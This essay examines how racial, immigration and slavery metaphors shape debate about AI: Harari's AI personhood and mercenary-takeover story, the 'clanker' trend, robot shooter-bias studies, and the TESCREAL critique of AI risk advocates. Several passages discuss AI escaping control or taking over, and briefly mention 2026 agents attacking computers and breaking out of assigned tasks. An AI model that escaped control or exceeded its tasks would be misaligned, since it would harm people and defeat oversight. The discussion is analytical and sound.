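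Calling a machine foreign can also change how people judge it. The psychologist Friederike Eyssel and her team showed German participants the same picture of a robot. Some heard that it had a German name and came from Germany, and others that it had a Turkish name and came from a university in Istanbul. In Bartneck's podcast episode *Robots and Racism* (2019), Eyssel says the participants rated the "German" robot as more capable, more sociable and even better designed. A government choosing between AI suppliers has good reason to ask who controls each model, but this kind of bias could lead it to reject a better product.

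Harari's main question for the leaders was whether they would recognise AIs as legal persons. A legal person has rights and duties under the law, such as the right to own property or to sue. Companies in many countries, some rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India are legal persons, but humans make decisions for them as executives, shareholders or trustees. Harari expects that AIs will soon be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a company without human help. If the United States recognised AIs as persons and they started millions of companies, other countries would have to admit those companies or cut themselves off from part of the American economy. The choice would be hardest in finance, where AIs might invent products too complex for any human regulator to understand.

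This argument doesn't depend on the comparison with immigrants. Countries already decide which foreign companies may trade and on what terms, and they could require every company to have a human director who answers for its conduct. A reader commenting on *Yuval Noah Harari*, an account of the speech by the Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva, asked how an AI would buy its freedom from its owner, and for what purpose. The owner matters because people harmed by an AI can usually sue someone. Legal personhood could take that protection away if it let a company shift the blame to an AI with no money.

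In the discussion after his speech, Harari told a different story, which he called part myth and part history. Vortigern, a king of the Britons, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the Britons were rich, weak and disunited, and took the country for themselves. Harari thinks leaders who plan to use AI in their wars overlook the possibility that it could take power from them in the same way.

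The mercenaries fit the idea of an AI takeover better than the immigrants do, because they ended up serving only themselves, while an AI loyal to Washington or Beijing is still under a government's control. A country can reduce foreign control by building its own AI, but a domestic system that escapes its makers is as dangerous as a foreign one. The story also makes the Britons partly responsible, since their king invited the mercenaries in.

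### Replacement

Great replacement theory is the false claim that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with non-white immigrants. The French writer Renaud Camus named the theory in his book *Le Grand Remplacement* (2011). He claimed that immigrants from Africa and the Middle East, many of them Muslim, were replacing the French, and that a political and business elite that treats people as interchangeable was helping them. The idea has older roots in antisemitism, and white nationalists who marched in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017 chanted that Jews would not replace them. In March 2019, a gunman whose manifesto was titled "The Great Replacement" murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Camus condemned the attack.

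The Great Replacement theory seems plausible to some people in European towns that migration really has changed, but nobody planned that change. People migrate for work, family or safety, and the governments accused of bringing them in spend large sums on keeping many of them out. The theory also assumes that a French citizen whose grandparents came from Algeria isn't really French. Without that assumption, nobody is replacing the French, whose ancestors come from more places than before.

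The American historian of racism Ibram X. Kendi applies the word "replace" to AI. The headline of his article in the online magazine The Emancipator, *Black and Brown People Are Not Coming to Replace You* (Kendi, 2026), continues "Unregulated AI Is." The subheading accuses AI investors such as Elon Musk of promoting great replacement theory so that people will overlook the damage AI is about to do.

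Most of what Kendi documents is about Musk. On 6 September 2026 the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt, and Musk wrote "well done" in German to its leader, Alice Weidel. He had earlier written that only the AfD could save Germany. Kendi calls the party neo-Nazi and says that it accuses "globalist elites" of enabling people of colour to replace white Germans. He also lists Musk's interests in AI: an early investment in DeepMind, his part in founding OpenAI in 2015, and xAI, which he founded in 2023 and which later became the parent company of the social network X. Kendi links to news reports for these facts, which show that Musk has backed both AI and a party that Kendi associates with replacement theory.

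Kendi presents the link between AI investment and the theory as a suspicion. After calling Musk a prime investor in both, he writes, "That's not a coincidence, I suspect." This is much weaker than the line under the headline, which states the motive as a fact and extends it to other AI investors. Musk's record is not evidence of what other investors want, and Musk himself may believe in both causes. He has also warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, which is hard to square with wanting people to ignore its dangers. Kendi could answer that talk of a future takeover also draws attention away from nearer harms. Messages or testimony in which an investor describes the purpose of spreading the theory would be much better evidence than a list of investments.

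Kendi's headline is structured much like the theory he rejects, with AI in place of immigrants and AI investors in place of "globalist elites". Readers are likely to conclude that they should be angry with the owners of AI companies and that the remedy is regulation. The word "unregulated" matters because it implies that the outcome depends on law and that AI isn't an unstoppable invasion. The headline rests on the assumption that fear of immigrants crowds out fear of AI. Some people fear both, and they could read it as confirming that somebody is coming to replace them.

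In the literal sense, AI replaces workers when an employer buys software that does part of their job and then employs fewer people. Employers often announce this, and anyone can check it against staffing figures. This kind of replacement requires no secret plan, and claiming that it happens differs from claiming that elites intend to replace humanity with machines.

The prediction that machines will replace workers can also sound like good news. In NPR's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025), Adam Dorr, who directs research at a think tank on technological disruption, predicts that within 15 to 20 years machines will do virtually everything a human can do, as well or better, for a tiny fraction of the cost. He sees this as a chance to free people from toil. Whether workers gain depends mainly on who owns the machines and how governments share out the income.

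### Robots as forced labourers

The word "robot" comes from the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play about an underclass, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, published in 1920 and first staged in January 1921. Čapek took the word from *robota*, Czech for forced labour. His robots are artificial creatures of flesh that a factory sells around the world as cheap workers. They revolt and kill every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

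The philosopher Robert Sparrow says in Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* that fears of a robot uprising are essentially fears of a revolt by slaves or the working class. In *Do robots have race?* (2019), he writes that Čapek was probably more concerned with class and the dehumanising effects of technology than with the slave trade. The association with slavery grew stronger when Americans took up the idea of robots. In the 1930s Westinghouse toured the United States with "Rastus the mechanical man", a robot with black rubber skin and cotton overalls that imitated a racist stereotype of a Black sharecropper. Its act included having an apple shot off its head.

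Later science fiction instead gave robots smooth white and silver surfaces that suggested a clean future. Sparrow examined 125 of the more human-looking robots in a research database and found that 90 had entirely or mostly white surfaces and only three had mainly black or brown ones. He describes modern robots as having white bodies but the souls of servants.

When people apply Čapek's story to AI, they cast AI systems as slaves and humans as masters. The comparison can lead listeners who sympathise with the slaves to want AIs freed, and those who identify with the masters to want them controlled more tightly. Both groups assume that AIs resent their work. Enslaved people rebelled because they suffered and because others had stolen their freedom, but an AI that has never felt anything could still have goals that conflict with people's, and kind treatment would not make it safe.

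The slave story also distorts the history of slavery. Slave revolts were attempts by wronged people to free themselves, so a warning that treats them as the model of disaster takes the slaveholder's point of view. The comparison would be much closer if AIs turned out to have feelings and interests.

### How "clanker" spread

In 2025 people on social media began to treat robots as an underclass in jokes. Their favourite insult was "clanker". The Daily Dot's *The way this could actually be our reality is terrifying* traces the word to a 1958 article by the science-fiction writer William Tenn. From 2005 onwards Star Wars made it popular as an insult for droids, and players of the Star Wars Battlefront games kept using it as a joke. The linguist Adam Aleksic told NPR that he remembered people writing in January 2025 that they needed a slur for AI. By that summer "clanker" had gone viral. In one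 video a man and a woman drive past a delivery robot that has stopped on the grass and shout the word at it. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona used it to promote a bill to help customer service callers reach a human.

Aleksic thinks the word "clanker" met a need because AI was taking jobs and replacing people who make a living online. But creators soon moved from insulting robots to acting out a future in which humans discriminate against them. In a video with more than 7.7 million views, a young Black man plays a father in 2044 who coughs "clanker" into his fist when his daughter brings home a robot boyfriend. Harari used almost the same scene in Davos when he asked how parents who dislike an immigrant boyfriend would feel about an AI one.

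Other skits copied segregation in the American South more closely. Creators put on heavy Southern accents, refused to serve robots in restaurants, or dressed as policemen and removed them from buses. Some mentioned "Rosa Sparks" and "George Droid", puns on Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in 1955, and George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020.

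In these skits, AIs stand for Black Americans, and a person who dislikes AI stands for the bigot. Taken seriously, the skits imply that opposition to AI is a prejudice that later generations will be ashamed of, much as the charge of speciesism does. The comparison assumes that AIs are a people whom humans can wrong. Few viewers seem to have concluded that opposing AI is a prejudice. Many commenters on one skit enjoyed it as an attack on AI, so some viewers can take a joke as contempt for machines while others take it as ridicule of that contempt.

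Many creators defended the skits as harmless satire about current fears of AI, and some viewers saw the parallels with segregation as a deliberate part of the joke. A Black creator who posts as supervillainsprax called the trend "stealth racism". He accepted that people naturally draw on history for such comedy and that some Black creators had done so too. But he objected to performers, particularly white ones, who dressed in the style of the slave-owning South, because he could no longer tell where the satire ended.

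Moya Bailey, a professor at Northwestern University who studies race and gender in the media, told Wired that people who chose racist humour "honestly wanted an excuse" to make jokes they already wanted to make. Users quoted in Salon's *Is “clanker” a slur?* made a similar accusation, and one wrote that the meme let white people almost say slurs "with plausible deniability". A short video rarely reveals its maker's motive, but its effect is easier to judge. Many of the jokes work only if the audience recognises a real slur or humiliation behind them. "Wireback", another insult for robots, echoes an old slur for Mexican migrants, and a viewer who has been called that slur will hear it whatever the speaker meant.

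### Whether "clanker" is a slur

The fullest study of this vocabulary is *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives* (Mütt, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Tartu in Estonia. Mütt defines a slur as a socially prohibited expression of contempt for people because they belong to a recognised social group. "Clanker" doesn't meet this definition because it is usually aimed at machines. Mütt studies how people nevertheless argue about it as if it were a slur.

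He analysed 20 English-language articles about robot insults and 177 items from 22 Reddit communities. Of the Reddit items, 118 were arguments about the words themselves, and the rest were background material such as memes and ranked lists of insults. In 14 of the 20 articles, the headline and the text didn't match. Thirteen of those headlines called the word a slur without hedging, while the text often softened the label or attributed it to someone else. Thirteen articles connected the trend with fear of losing work. Eleven raised moral concerns, for instance that the jokes trivialise real discrimination, but left them unresolved. The reporters rarely quoted members of the communities that real slurs target.

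Axios was the clearest exception to calling "clanker" a slur. In Mütt's account, it openly challenged the label, drawing on the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, and described the word as derogatory instead. Nunberg had argued that "slur" is a modern category, which took shape in the late twentieth century during struggles over racism and over who may name a group. Contempt for groups is much older than this habit of classing words as forbidden. The category's recent origin helps explain why people disagree about "clanker", which has the sound and social thrill of a forbidden word but doesn't target a human group.

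Aleksic also prefers "derogatory". He points out that an insult modelled on ethnic slurs creates an outgroup and raises machines to the level of humans so that people can dehumanise them. Speakers who mean to belittle AI therefore credit it with more personality than it has.

On Reddit, Mütt found people using robot insults as substitutes for racial slurs. The clearest case was a word that combines "clanker" with the n-word. He also found many users who rejected such words, argued over which ones crossed the line, and worried that they would discredit serious criticism of AI. He mainly concludes that these arguments made the insults widely recognisable before people had agreed on what they meant. Because he chose material full of disputes, his sample cannot show how common racist use is, and he didn't test whether the jokes affect how people treat human minorities.

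The insult may also affect how people think about AI. Mütt suggests that "clanker" can deflate grand claims about AI by making it sound mechanical and ridiculous. That may help counter advertising, but it encourages people to underestimate AI. Someone who pictures a clumsy tin droid will find it harder to take seriously a system that could outwit its supervisors.

### Experiments on robots and race

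Psychologists have tested whether people apply racial stereotypes to robots. *Robots and racism* (Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments. It adapted a test that Joshua Correll and other psychologists developed after New York police killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed Black immigrant, in 1999, when he reached for his wallet and they mistook it for a gun. Participants play a police officer who sees a Black or white man holding either a gun or a harmless object, and has less than a second to decide whether to shoot. They show shooter bias if they are faster to shoot an armed man when he is Black, and faster to hold fire on an unarmed man when he is white.

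Bartneck, of the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, and his colleagues added pictures of Nao, a small humanoid robot, recoloured with human skin tones. The 163 participants (World Economic Forum, 2019) were all in the United States and took part online, Bartneck told IEEE Spectrum (Ackerman, *Study*, 2018). They showed the same bias towards robots as towards people. *Scientists determine ‘shooter bias’ extends to black robots* (The Next Web, 2018) reports that the researchers separately asked other people what race the robots were. Only 11.3% chose "does not apply" for the black robot and 7.5% for the white one, though the question may have encouraged people to name a race.

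Critics objected that participants had rated Black and white Americans before the test and had seen human targets during it, so race was already on their minds. Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck therefore removed the human targets and saved every question about race until the end (*Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, 2019). They analysed results from 106 people, who each responded to 128 pictures. The table gives average reaction times in milliseconds.

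| | Black robot | White robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed, first half | 581 | 582 | −1 |
| Armed, second half | 581 | 580 | +1 |
| Unarmed, first half | 638 | 633 | +5 |
| Unarmed, second half | 627 | 619 | +8 |

Participants took longer to hold fire when an unarmed robot was black. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was less than a hundredth of a second. Participants were no quicker to shoot an armed black robot, and they made about the same number of mistakes with robots of either colour. The experiment addresses the critics' objections, but it found a narrower bias than the 2018 study did.

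In a second experiment, with 312 people, Addison and colleagues added a brown robot and showed each participant one of three robot models. They concluded that the new colour "removed shooter bias tendencies entirely". Kumar Yogeeswaran, the social psychologist on the team, offered Bartneck several possible reasons. A third colour may change what people compare the black robot with, or variety may make them rely less on group stereotypes. People also disagreed about the brown robot's race, so it may have called up several stereotypes at once.

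However, "entirely" is too strong. The overall result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which doesn't show that there was no effect. People who saw a model called Robosapien still took about 9 milliseconds longer to hold fire when it was black than when it was white. The second experiment also used fewer pictures per person, so the brown robot wasn't the only change.

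In *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, He, Zhang and Barfield (2025) asked 421 Americans to choose a robot for each of four workplaces from six versions that differed only in colour. Participants favoured light-skinned robots for the hospital and home tutoring, and accepted dark ones more readily on the building site and the sports field. The researchers then added a human worker to each scene and tested another 617 people, who were nearly six times as likely as the first group to pick a robot whose skin tone matched the worker's, according to Scientific American. Many gave practical reasons, such as that a white robot looks cleaner in a hospital and a dark one hides dirt on a building site. Yet about half of all choices went to the silver and teal robots, so many people avoided skin colours when they could.

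Other researchers have found little or no racial effect. The anthropologist Lionel Obadia has watched people meet real robots in Europe and Asia and has not found race to be a significant factor. He doubts that results from American participants looking at pictures apply elsewhere. Bartneck himself says that nobody cares about the colour of a washing machine, and he warns against sensationalism.

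Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban reported in 2022 that a humanoid robot's skin tone had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped it. Participants seemed to judge it simply as a robot. Prejudice against robots as nonhumans can exist without racial bias, and it is more relevant than prejudice about skin tone to most of today's AI, which has no skin and usually no body.

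## The claim that AI risk thinking descends from racism and eugenics

Some scholars argue that racial ideas helped to shape both the fear of superhuman AI and the ambition to build it. Their evidence comes partly from pictures and stories about AI, and partly from the history of the movements to which many who gave early warnings about AI belonged.

### Why people picture AI as white

In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) found that designers and artists mostly present intelligent machines as white in colour, ethnicity or both, across humanoid robots, chatbots and voice assistants, stock images, and film and television. Sophia, a robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in 2017, has the face of a white woman. Voices also suggest race, through accent and dialect. Cave and Dihal repeat a story about a former Apple employee whose team was teaching Siri to recognise Australian,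 Singaporean and Indian English. When he asked about African American English, his boss answered, "Well, Apple products are for the premium market."

To examine stock images, they ran two Google searches in April 2020 through a browser that hid their location and search history. The phrase "artificial intelligence" brought up many abstract brains and circuits. The only human-like images they counted were two of white people's hands and two of white robots. Adding the word "robot" brought up more white robots. In film, white actors play the Terminator, RoboCop and Ava in *Ex Machina*, and voice the bodiless HAL 9000 and Samantha in *Her*.

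The simplest explanation is that a mostly white industry treats whiteness as the default. Cave and Dihal think this is not enough, because the same industry has often portrayed aliens as other races. Ming the Merciless, the alien emperor in the *Flash Gordon* comics of the 1930s, is an East Asian stereotype. They add two explanations. Western culture has long associated intelligence, professional work and power with white people, so a machine with those qualities looks white. A white robot servant also lets white people imagine a life of leisure without the women of colour who now do much of the cleaning and caring.

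Cave and Dihal connect whiteness to the fear of a superior machine through its association with power. They argue that when white people imagine beings that could surpass them, those beings don't resemble people whom white culture has ranked as inferior. They call it "unimaginable to a White audience" that Black machines could surpass white people. This would explain why the rebels in *Blade Runner* are white, although the story follows the pattern of a slave revolt.

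Cave and Dihal describe their method as qualitative and say their interpretations need further investigation. The pattern is easy to see, but its cause is harder to establish because Hollywood gave most leading roles of every kind to white actors. A fair test would compare AI characters with human characters in films of the same period. Ming is also an awkward example for them. His weapons threaten the whole earth, which suggests white audiences could imagine a powerful enemy who wasn't white.

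Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021), a hostile reply to Cave and Dihal, objects that the essence of AI is "the automation of mathematics and logic". This misses their point, because they were writing about how people portray AI. But that focus also limits what anyone can conclude from their work. The Terminator's skin colour may reveal something about its audience, but it isn't evidence for or against the danger of a real system.

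### Ali on the fear of white decline

Syed Mustafa Ali, who studies race and computing at the Open University in Britain, makes a bolder claim. In the journal Zygon in 2019, he argued that talk of existential risk from AI restates an older anxiety about the end of white dominance. He calls this anxiety "White Crisis". One of his examples is Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920), which warned that the growing numbers and power of other races threatened white supremacy. Ali's argument runs roughly as follows:

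1. Since Columbus sailed in 1492, Europeans have built a world order that ranks peoples by race and treats Europeans as the most fully human.
2. When other peoples challenge that order, those at the top feel that the world itself is ending. Ali sees a medieval precedent in the monk Joachim of Fiore, who linked the Muslim ruler Saladin with the Antichrist and whose prophecies later influenced Columbus.
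3. As non-white people win recognition as fully human, the dividing line moves. Technologically enhanced "transhumans", most of them white and Western, become the new top rank, and everyone else is merely human.
4. Warnings about AI help to preserve the ranking, because they cast a mostly white group of experts as the people who will save the world.

Ali treats racial anxiety as one of several contributing causes. *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (Ali, 2024) develops the same line of thought and outlines a stance against AI.

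Ali is right that the people who built up the study of existential risk were largely white, Western and male. That is a good reason to ask whose interests they overlooked, but it doesn't show that they were motivated by fear of racial decline. One of his examples is a 2017 magazine feature on "Earth's Guardians" with a photograph of six white Europeans, which shows whom the editors chose to picture. Better evidence would be letters or interviews in which people connect fear of AI to fear of racial decline, or a survey showing that those who worry about white decline also worry more about AI. A simpler explanation for the recent growth in concern is that AI systems have become much more capable.

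Ali adds that people should judge the plausibility of apocalyptic AI politically rather than through science or philosophy. This is the weakest part of his case. Political analysis can explain why a society listens to one warning and ignores another, but finding out whether an AI system will escape control requires studying AI systems.

### The TESCREAL argument step by step

The best-known version of this argument comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who once belonged to the longtermist movement. While writing a paper on the people behind the AI industry, they kept having to list the same overlapping affiliations, so they made an acronym out of them. Torres presented the acronym to general readers in a 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*,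 and the paper was published in *First Monday* in April 2024.

| Letters | Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond human biological limits |
| E | Extropianism | Progress and self-transformation have no fixed limit; this was the first organised transhumanist movement, around Max More's Extropy Institute |
| S | Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will lead to a superintelligence and transform the world |
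| C | Cosmism (its modern form) | Humans and their successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| R | Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason better; its main forum is Eliezer Yudkowsky's LessWrong |
| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good |
| L | Longtermism | Improving the distant future is a leading moral priority |

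Gebru and Torres explained their reasoning at a public event, whose transcript is Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* It has six main steps:

1. Torres calls early eugenics, which tried to control who had children, the first wave. In the United States, state programmes sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of them poor, disabled or from minorities.
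2. Some eugenicists wanted to go further and create a species superior to humans. The British biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and became president of the Eugenics Society two years later.
3. Genetic engineering in the 1970s, and later hopes for nanotechnology and AI, suggested ways to change people directly instead of over many generations. Torres calls this the second wave, and dates modern transhumanism to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the old ambition met the new methods.
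4. The other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or share people, money and aims with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, took part in the extropian movement, helped to found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.
5. People from these movements made artificial general intelligence (AGI) a goal. Ben Goertzel, a leading cosmist, co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, and Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from investors with ties to effective altruism.
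6. The drive to build AGI therefore continues the eugenic tradition, and the prejudices of the old eugenicists are still common among the people behind it.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, Gebru and Torres add that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that their makers use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

The middle steps are strong as a history of influence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both called themselves transhumanists, and they did more than almost anyone to make AI risk a subject of study. The founders of DeepMind met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference on the singularity. But this early influence doesn't show that the ideology still drives the industry. Companies would have plenty of reason to build a machine that could do most paid work even if cosmism had never existed.

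Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. They argue that nobody can adequately test a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas engineers can test a single-purpose system against its purpose. Many people who fear an AI takeover make much the same argument.

The TESCREAL bundle includes both accelerationists, who want AI sooner, and "doomers", a mostly pejorative name for people who think AI is likely to cause catastrophe. Torres argued in Truthdig that the two camps share a vision of digital minds, immortality and space colonies, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Yudkowsky partly fits this description, since he hopes humanity will build superintelligence one day. But he wants to halt its development now, while accelerationists oppose restrictions, so voters can't tell from the label "TESCREAList" which laws someone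 would support.

### Two uses of the acronym in 2026

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, uses the TESCREAL bundle to explain where money and political power are going. She wrote in September, after SpaceX's share sale in June had briefly made Elon Musk a trillionaire. She says much of the company's pitch to investors depended on the claim that AGI or something greater is close. She calls the beliefs behind such claims an "AI cult" and asks why governments are betting the economy and democracy on them. Some of her colleagues dislike the word TESCREAL, and she is willing to replace it with another name, such as the writer Adam Becker's "the ideology of technological salvation".

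Maréchal is right that a sales pitch to investors needs checking. But she describes AGI as a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings", and hardly any AI researcher defines it that way. An AI can do damage without being any of these things. The agents that attacked other companies' computers in 2026 were not omnipotent. Using the word "cult" also encourages readers to look for what is wrong with AI researchers instead of checking whether their beliefs are accurate.

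The following month, Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, applied the TESCREAL bundle directly to the warnings about AI. She calls it one of the most common belief systems behind the alarm that AI company employees and executives have raised, and says its adherents present the white supremacist and patriarchal outlook of the old eugenicists as objective truth. She accepts that individual whistleblowers may have other motives. Her suspicion comes partly from three questions she thinks the experts can't answer: why the companies don't shut their systems down if extinction is near, how the machines would kill everyone, and what the first signs were.

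These are fair questions, and people who warn about AI have offered answers to all of them. Companies usually say that rivals would carry on without them, which is convenient for them but also what one would expect to hear in a dangerous commercial race. Researchers have described several ways an AI could cause mass death, including engineered diseases and the takeover of weapons or infrastructure. As early signs, they cite cases of AI agents breaking out of their assigned tasks. Wallens may find these answers unconvincing, but she would have to discuss them to show that they are wrong.

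Her account also shows how a seven-part label can lose accuracy as writers repeat it. She says extropians regard human cloning as the best way to improve humanity, but cloning was not central to Max More's published principles, which were about limitless progress, self-transformation and an open society.

### Is the TESCREAL account a conspiracy theory?

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, reply from the political left. They argue that Gebru and Torres use the methods of a conspiracy theory, linking scattered thinkers, companies, universities and charities and presenting them as a single toxic project of Silicon Valley's elite. Hughes and Sennesh share some of the criticisms of these ideologies and of the elites who promote them, but they say each philosophy also has a progressive wing, which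 the critics leave out. They also argue that condemning all of the philosophies together makes it harder for the left to think about new technology. They were still making this case in November 2025 as guests on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

Hughes has a stake in the dispute because the acronym covers him too. His book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) set out a democratic form of transhumanism, which makes him a counterexample to the idea that transhumanism must be reactionary.

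The charge of conspiracy thinking is only partly right. A conspiracy theory involves a secret plot, and most of what Gebru and Torres describe happened in public, in books, conferences and funding announcements. Grouping people by their shared beliefs is ordinary intellectual history, even when the label is unflattering. The charge is more accurate when critics claim to know hidden motives. Wallens claims in her subtitle that talk of a rogue AI apocalypse serves to "Conceal Their True Reactionary Aims". To support that, she would need evidence of concealment, such as private messages in which executives admit that they don't believe their own warnings.

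The account also resembles a conspiracy theory when no evidence could contradict it. A critic can blame the ideology's utopianism when a company builds AGI quickly, and its fixation on apocalypse when the company's employees call for a halt. To be useful, the theory would have to rule out in advance some things that TESCREALists might do.

### Differences inside the bundle and warnings from outside it

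In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. Brennan, whose essay appeared in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, objects that Gebru and Torres treat separate philosophies as one movement and take thought experiments out of context. Torres's talk included a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's that may illustrate the second objection. Yudkowsky asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people to get a speck in the eye, and he answered that the specks are worse. Many people find that answer repellent, but he was testing whether tiny harms add up, not recommending torture.

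Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* compares the acronym to a stereotype about the people of a town, because it reduces a varied set of ideas to one crude picture. The people it groups together often don't recognise one another. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked that he is apparently great friends with cosmists, although he has never met one. An effective altruist who pays for malaria nets may have no opinion about uploading minds to computers.

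Some critics of these movements concede that people within them hold different views. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is scathing about existential risk studies and effective altruism but says that neither is monolithic. Globaia's guide to the First Monday paper likewise says that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies believes all the views it describes, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those views. These concessions are sensible, but they weaken any attempt to infer what a particular person thinks from their association with the ideologies.

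The bundle also leaves out many of the people who warn about AI. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines would probably take control in the end, and he cited Butler's *Erewhon*. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they can't stop had better be sure they gave it the right purpose. Both men died long before anyone organised an extropian or longtermist movement. Geoffrey Hinton gives similar warnings today and belongs to none of the seven camps. Others who warn about AI are openly hostile to those camps. The AI Frontiers essay that accuses utilitarians of disloyalty to "team humanity" presents AI as a threat because the people building it might welcome a successor to the human species.

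Gebru and Torres could answer that Bostrom and Yudkowsky made AI risk a respectable subject and that people who later warned about it absorbed their ideas. This is probably true of some of them, but a person can adopt a transhumanist's argument without becoming a transhumanist.

### What some founders believed

The debate conflates three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The most modest is that some founders of these movements held racist or eugenic views. Historians can establish this from the founders' own words and actions, and in several cases the evidence is clear.

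Huxley was a committed eugenicist. In 1996 Bostrom wrote in an email to an extropian mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He published the email himself in January 2023, apologizing for it and repudiating it, but he declined to take a position on whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses selecting embryos for intelligence, which many scholars would call a form of eugenics.

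Other examples are weaker. Torres told Truthdig's audience that leading longtermists have cited Charles Murray with approval. Murray co-wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994), which suggested that genes may partly explain differences in test scores between races, but he has also written about welfare and social class, so the relevance of these citations depends on what each longtermist cited him for. Torres also mentions Peter Singer's argument that parents may sometimes choose to end the life of a severely disabled newborn. Many disabled people find this argument abhorrent and, with good reason, call it prejudice against them. But the argument is not about race, and Singer's work on animals begins by condemning racism.

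Huxley's record shows why charges of racism and eugenics need separate evidence. In 1939 he and other geneticists signed a manifesto that rejected the idea that some peoples have a monopoly on good genes, but he later led the Eugenics Society.

Nobody has measured how common such attitudes are in the bundle, though Torres says that once you start looking for them, "they show up everywhere". Someone who searches decades of emails, books and forum posts for offensive remarks will find some in almost any large group. To show that these movements are worse than others, a researcher would have to compare them with a similar group, such as academic philosophers or software engineers outside the bundle.

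### Whether the ideas depend on those beliefs

The basic case for AI risk is that people may lose control of AIs that are more capable than them and have conflicting aims. This argument doesn't depend on any belief about race, heredity or the worth of different humans, so someone who thinks that all people are equal in every respect can accept it.

The best argument for a hidden dependence concerns the word "intelligence". The term "superintelligence" suggests a single scale on which minds can be ranked, and scientists who wanted to rank races did much to popularise such scales. Cave and Dihal point out that a common definition of intelligence as a "general mental capability" comes from the psychologist Linda Gottfredson. She first published it in 1994, in a statement defending mainstream intelligence research during the quarrel over *The Bell Curve*.

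This history is a good reason to use the word "intelligence" carefully, but the case for AI risk doesn't depend on it. A worried engineer can instead list abilities that testers can measure separately, such as breaking into computers, making long plans, persuading people and designing better AI. If one system did all of these better than any human team, it could be dangerous whether or not general intelligence exists in people.

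Some claims about existential risk do depend on transhumanism. Grba discusses Bostrom's influential 2002 essay, which counts a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. By that definition, a peaceful and fair world that never developed much new technology would be a disaster comparable to nuclear war. Few people would agree unless they already thought humanity ought to become something more. But people with almost any values, including those who want humans to stay exactly as they are, would consider human extinction a catastrophe.

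Even transhumanism doesn't logically require a ranking of races. Hughes wants enhancement to be safe and available to everyone. Torres says that scholars uncontroversially class transhumanism as "liberal eugenics", in which parents, not the state, choose their children's traits. If "eugenics" means any use of technology to improve inherited human traits, much of transhumanism qualifies. But that broad definition doesn't imply forced sterilisation or racial ranking, so a critic who uses the word to suggest them has to argue for the connection. Torres does argue that liberal eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. For example, parents who chose not to screen their embryos might face pressure from insurers or neighbours. That is a serious objection to a policy on human reproduction, but it has no bearing on whether an AI might escape control.

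### Whether the risk estimates are wrong

The third claim, that estimates of AI risk are wrong because of where the ideas came from, is an example of the genetic fallacy. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a lifelong eugenicist, popularised the test of statistical significance that scientists still use. Psychologists used the same kind of test to measure racial bias towards black and white robots. Anyone who rejects a result because of its eugenic origins would also have to reject much of the evidence for racial bias.

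*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their language to religious and political arguments of the early and middle twentieth century. If origins could refute AI risk thinking, they would also refute the critics' ideas.

Background does matter for claims that people take on trust, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much:

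Odds of danger after a warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

Suppose a reader starts with a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 19. She hears a warning from a group of experts and thinks they would be four times as likely to give it if the danger were real as if it were not. Her odds rise to 4 to 19, or about 17%. Later she learns that their ideology would have led them to give the same warning in either case. The warning is then no longer evidence of danger, so she returns to 5%.

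Her estimate of the danger doesn't fall to zero, because learning that a witness is unreliable only takes away what that witness had added. She also keeps what she has learned from other sources, such as experts who don't share the ideology or tests that outsiders have repeated. Torres and Gebru's history gives her a reason to rely less on the opinions of committed transhumanists. They would need evidence about AI systems to show that the danger is smaller than she first thought.

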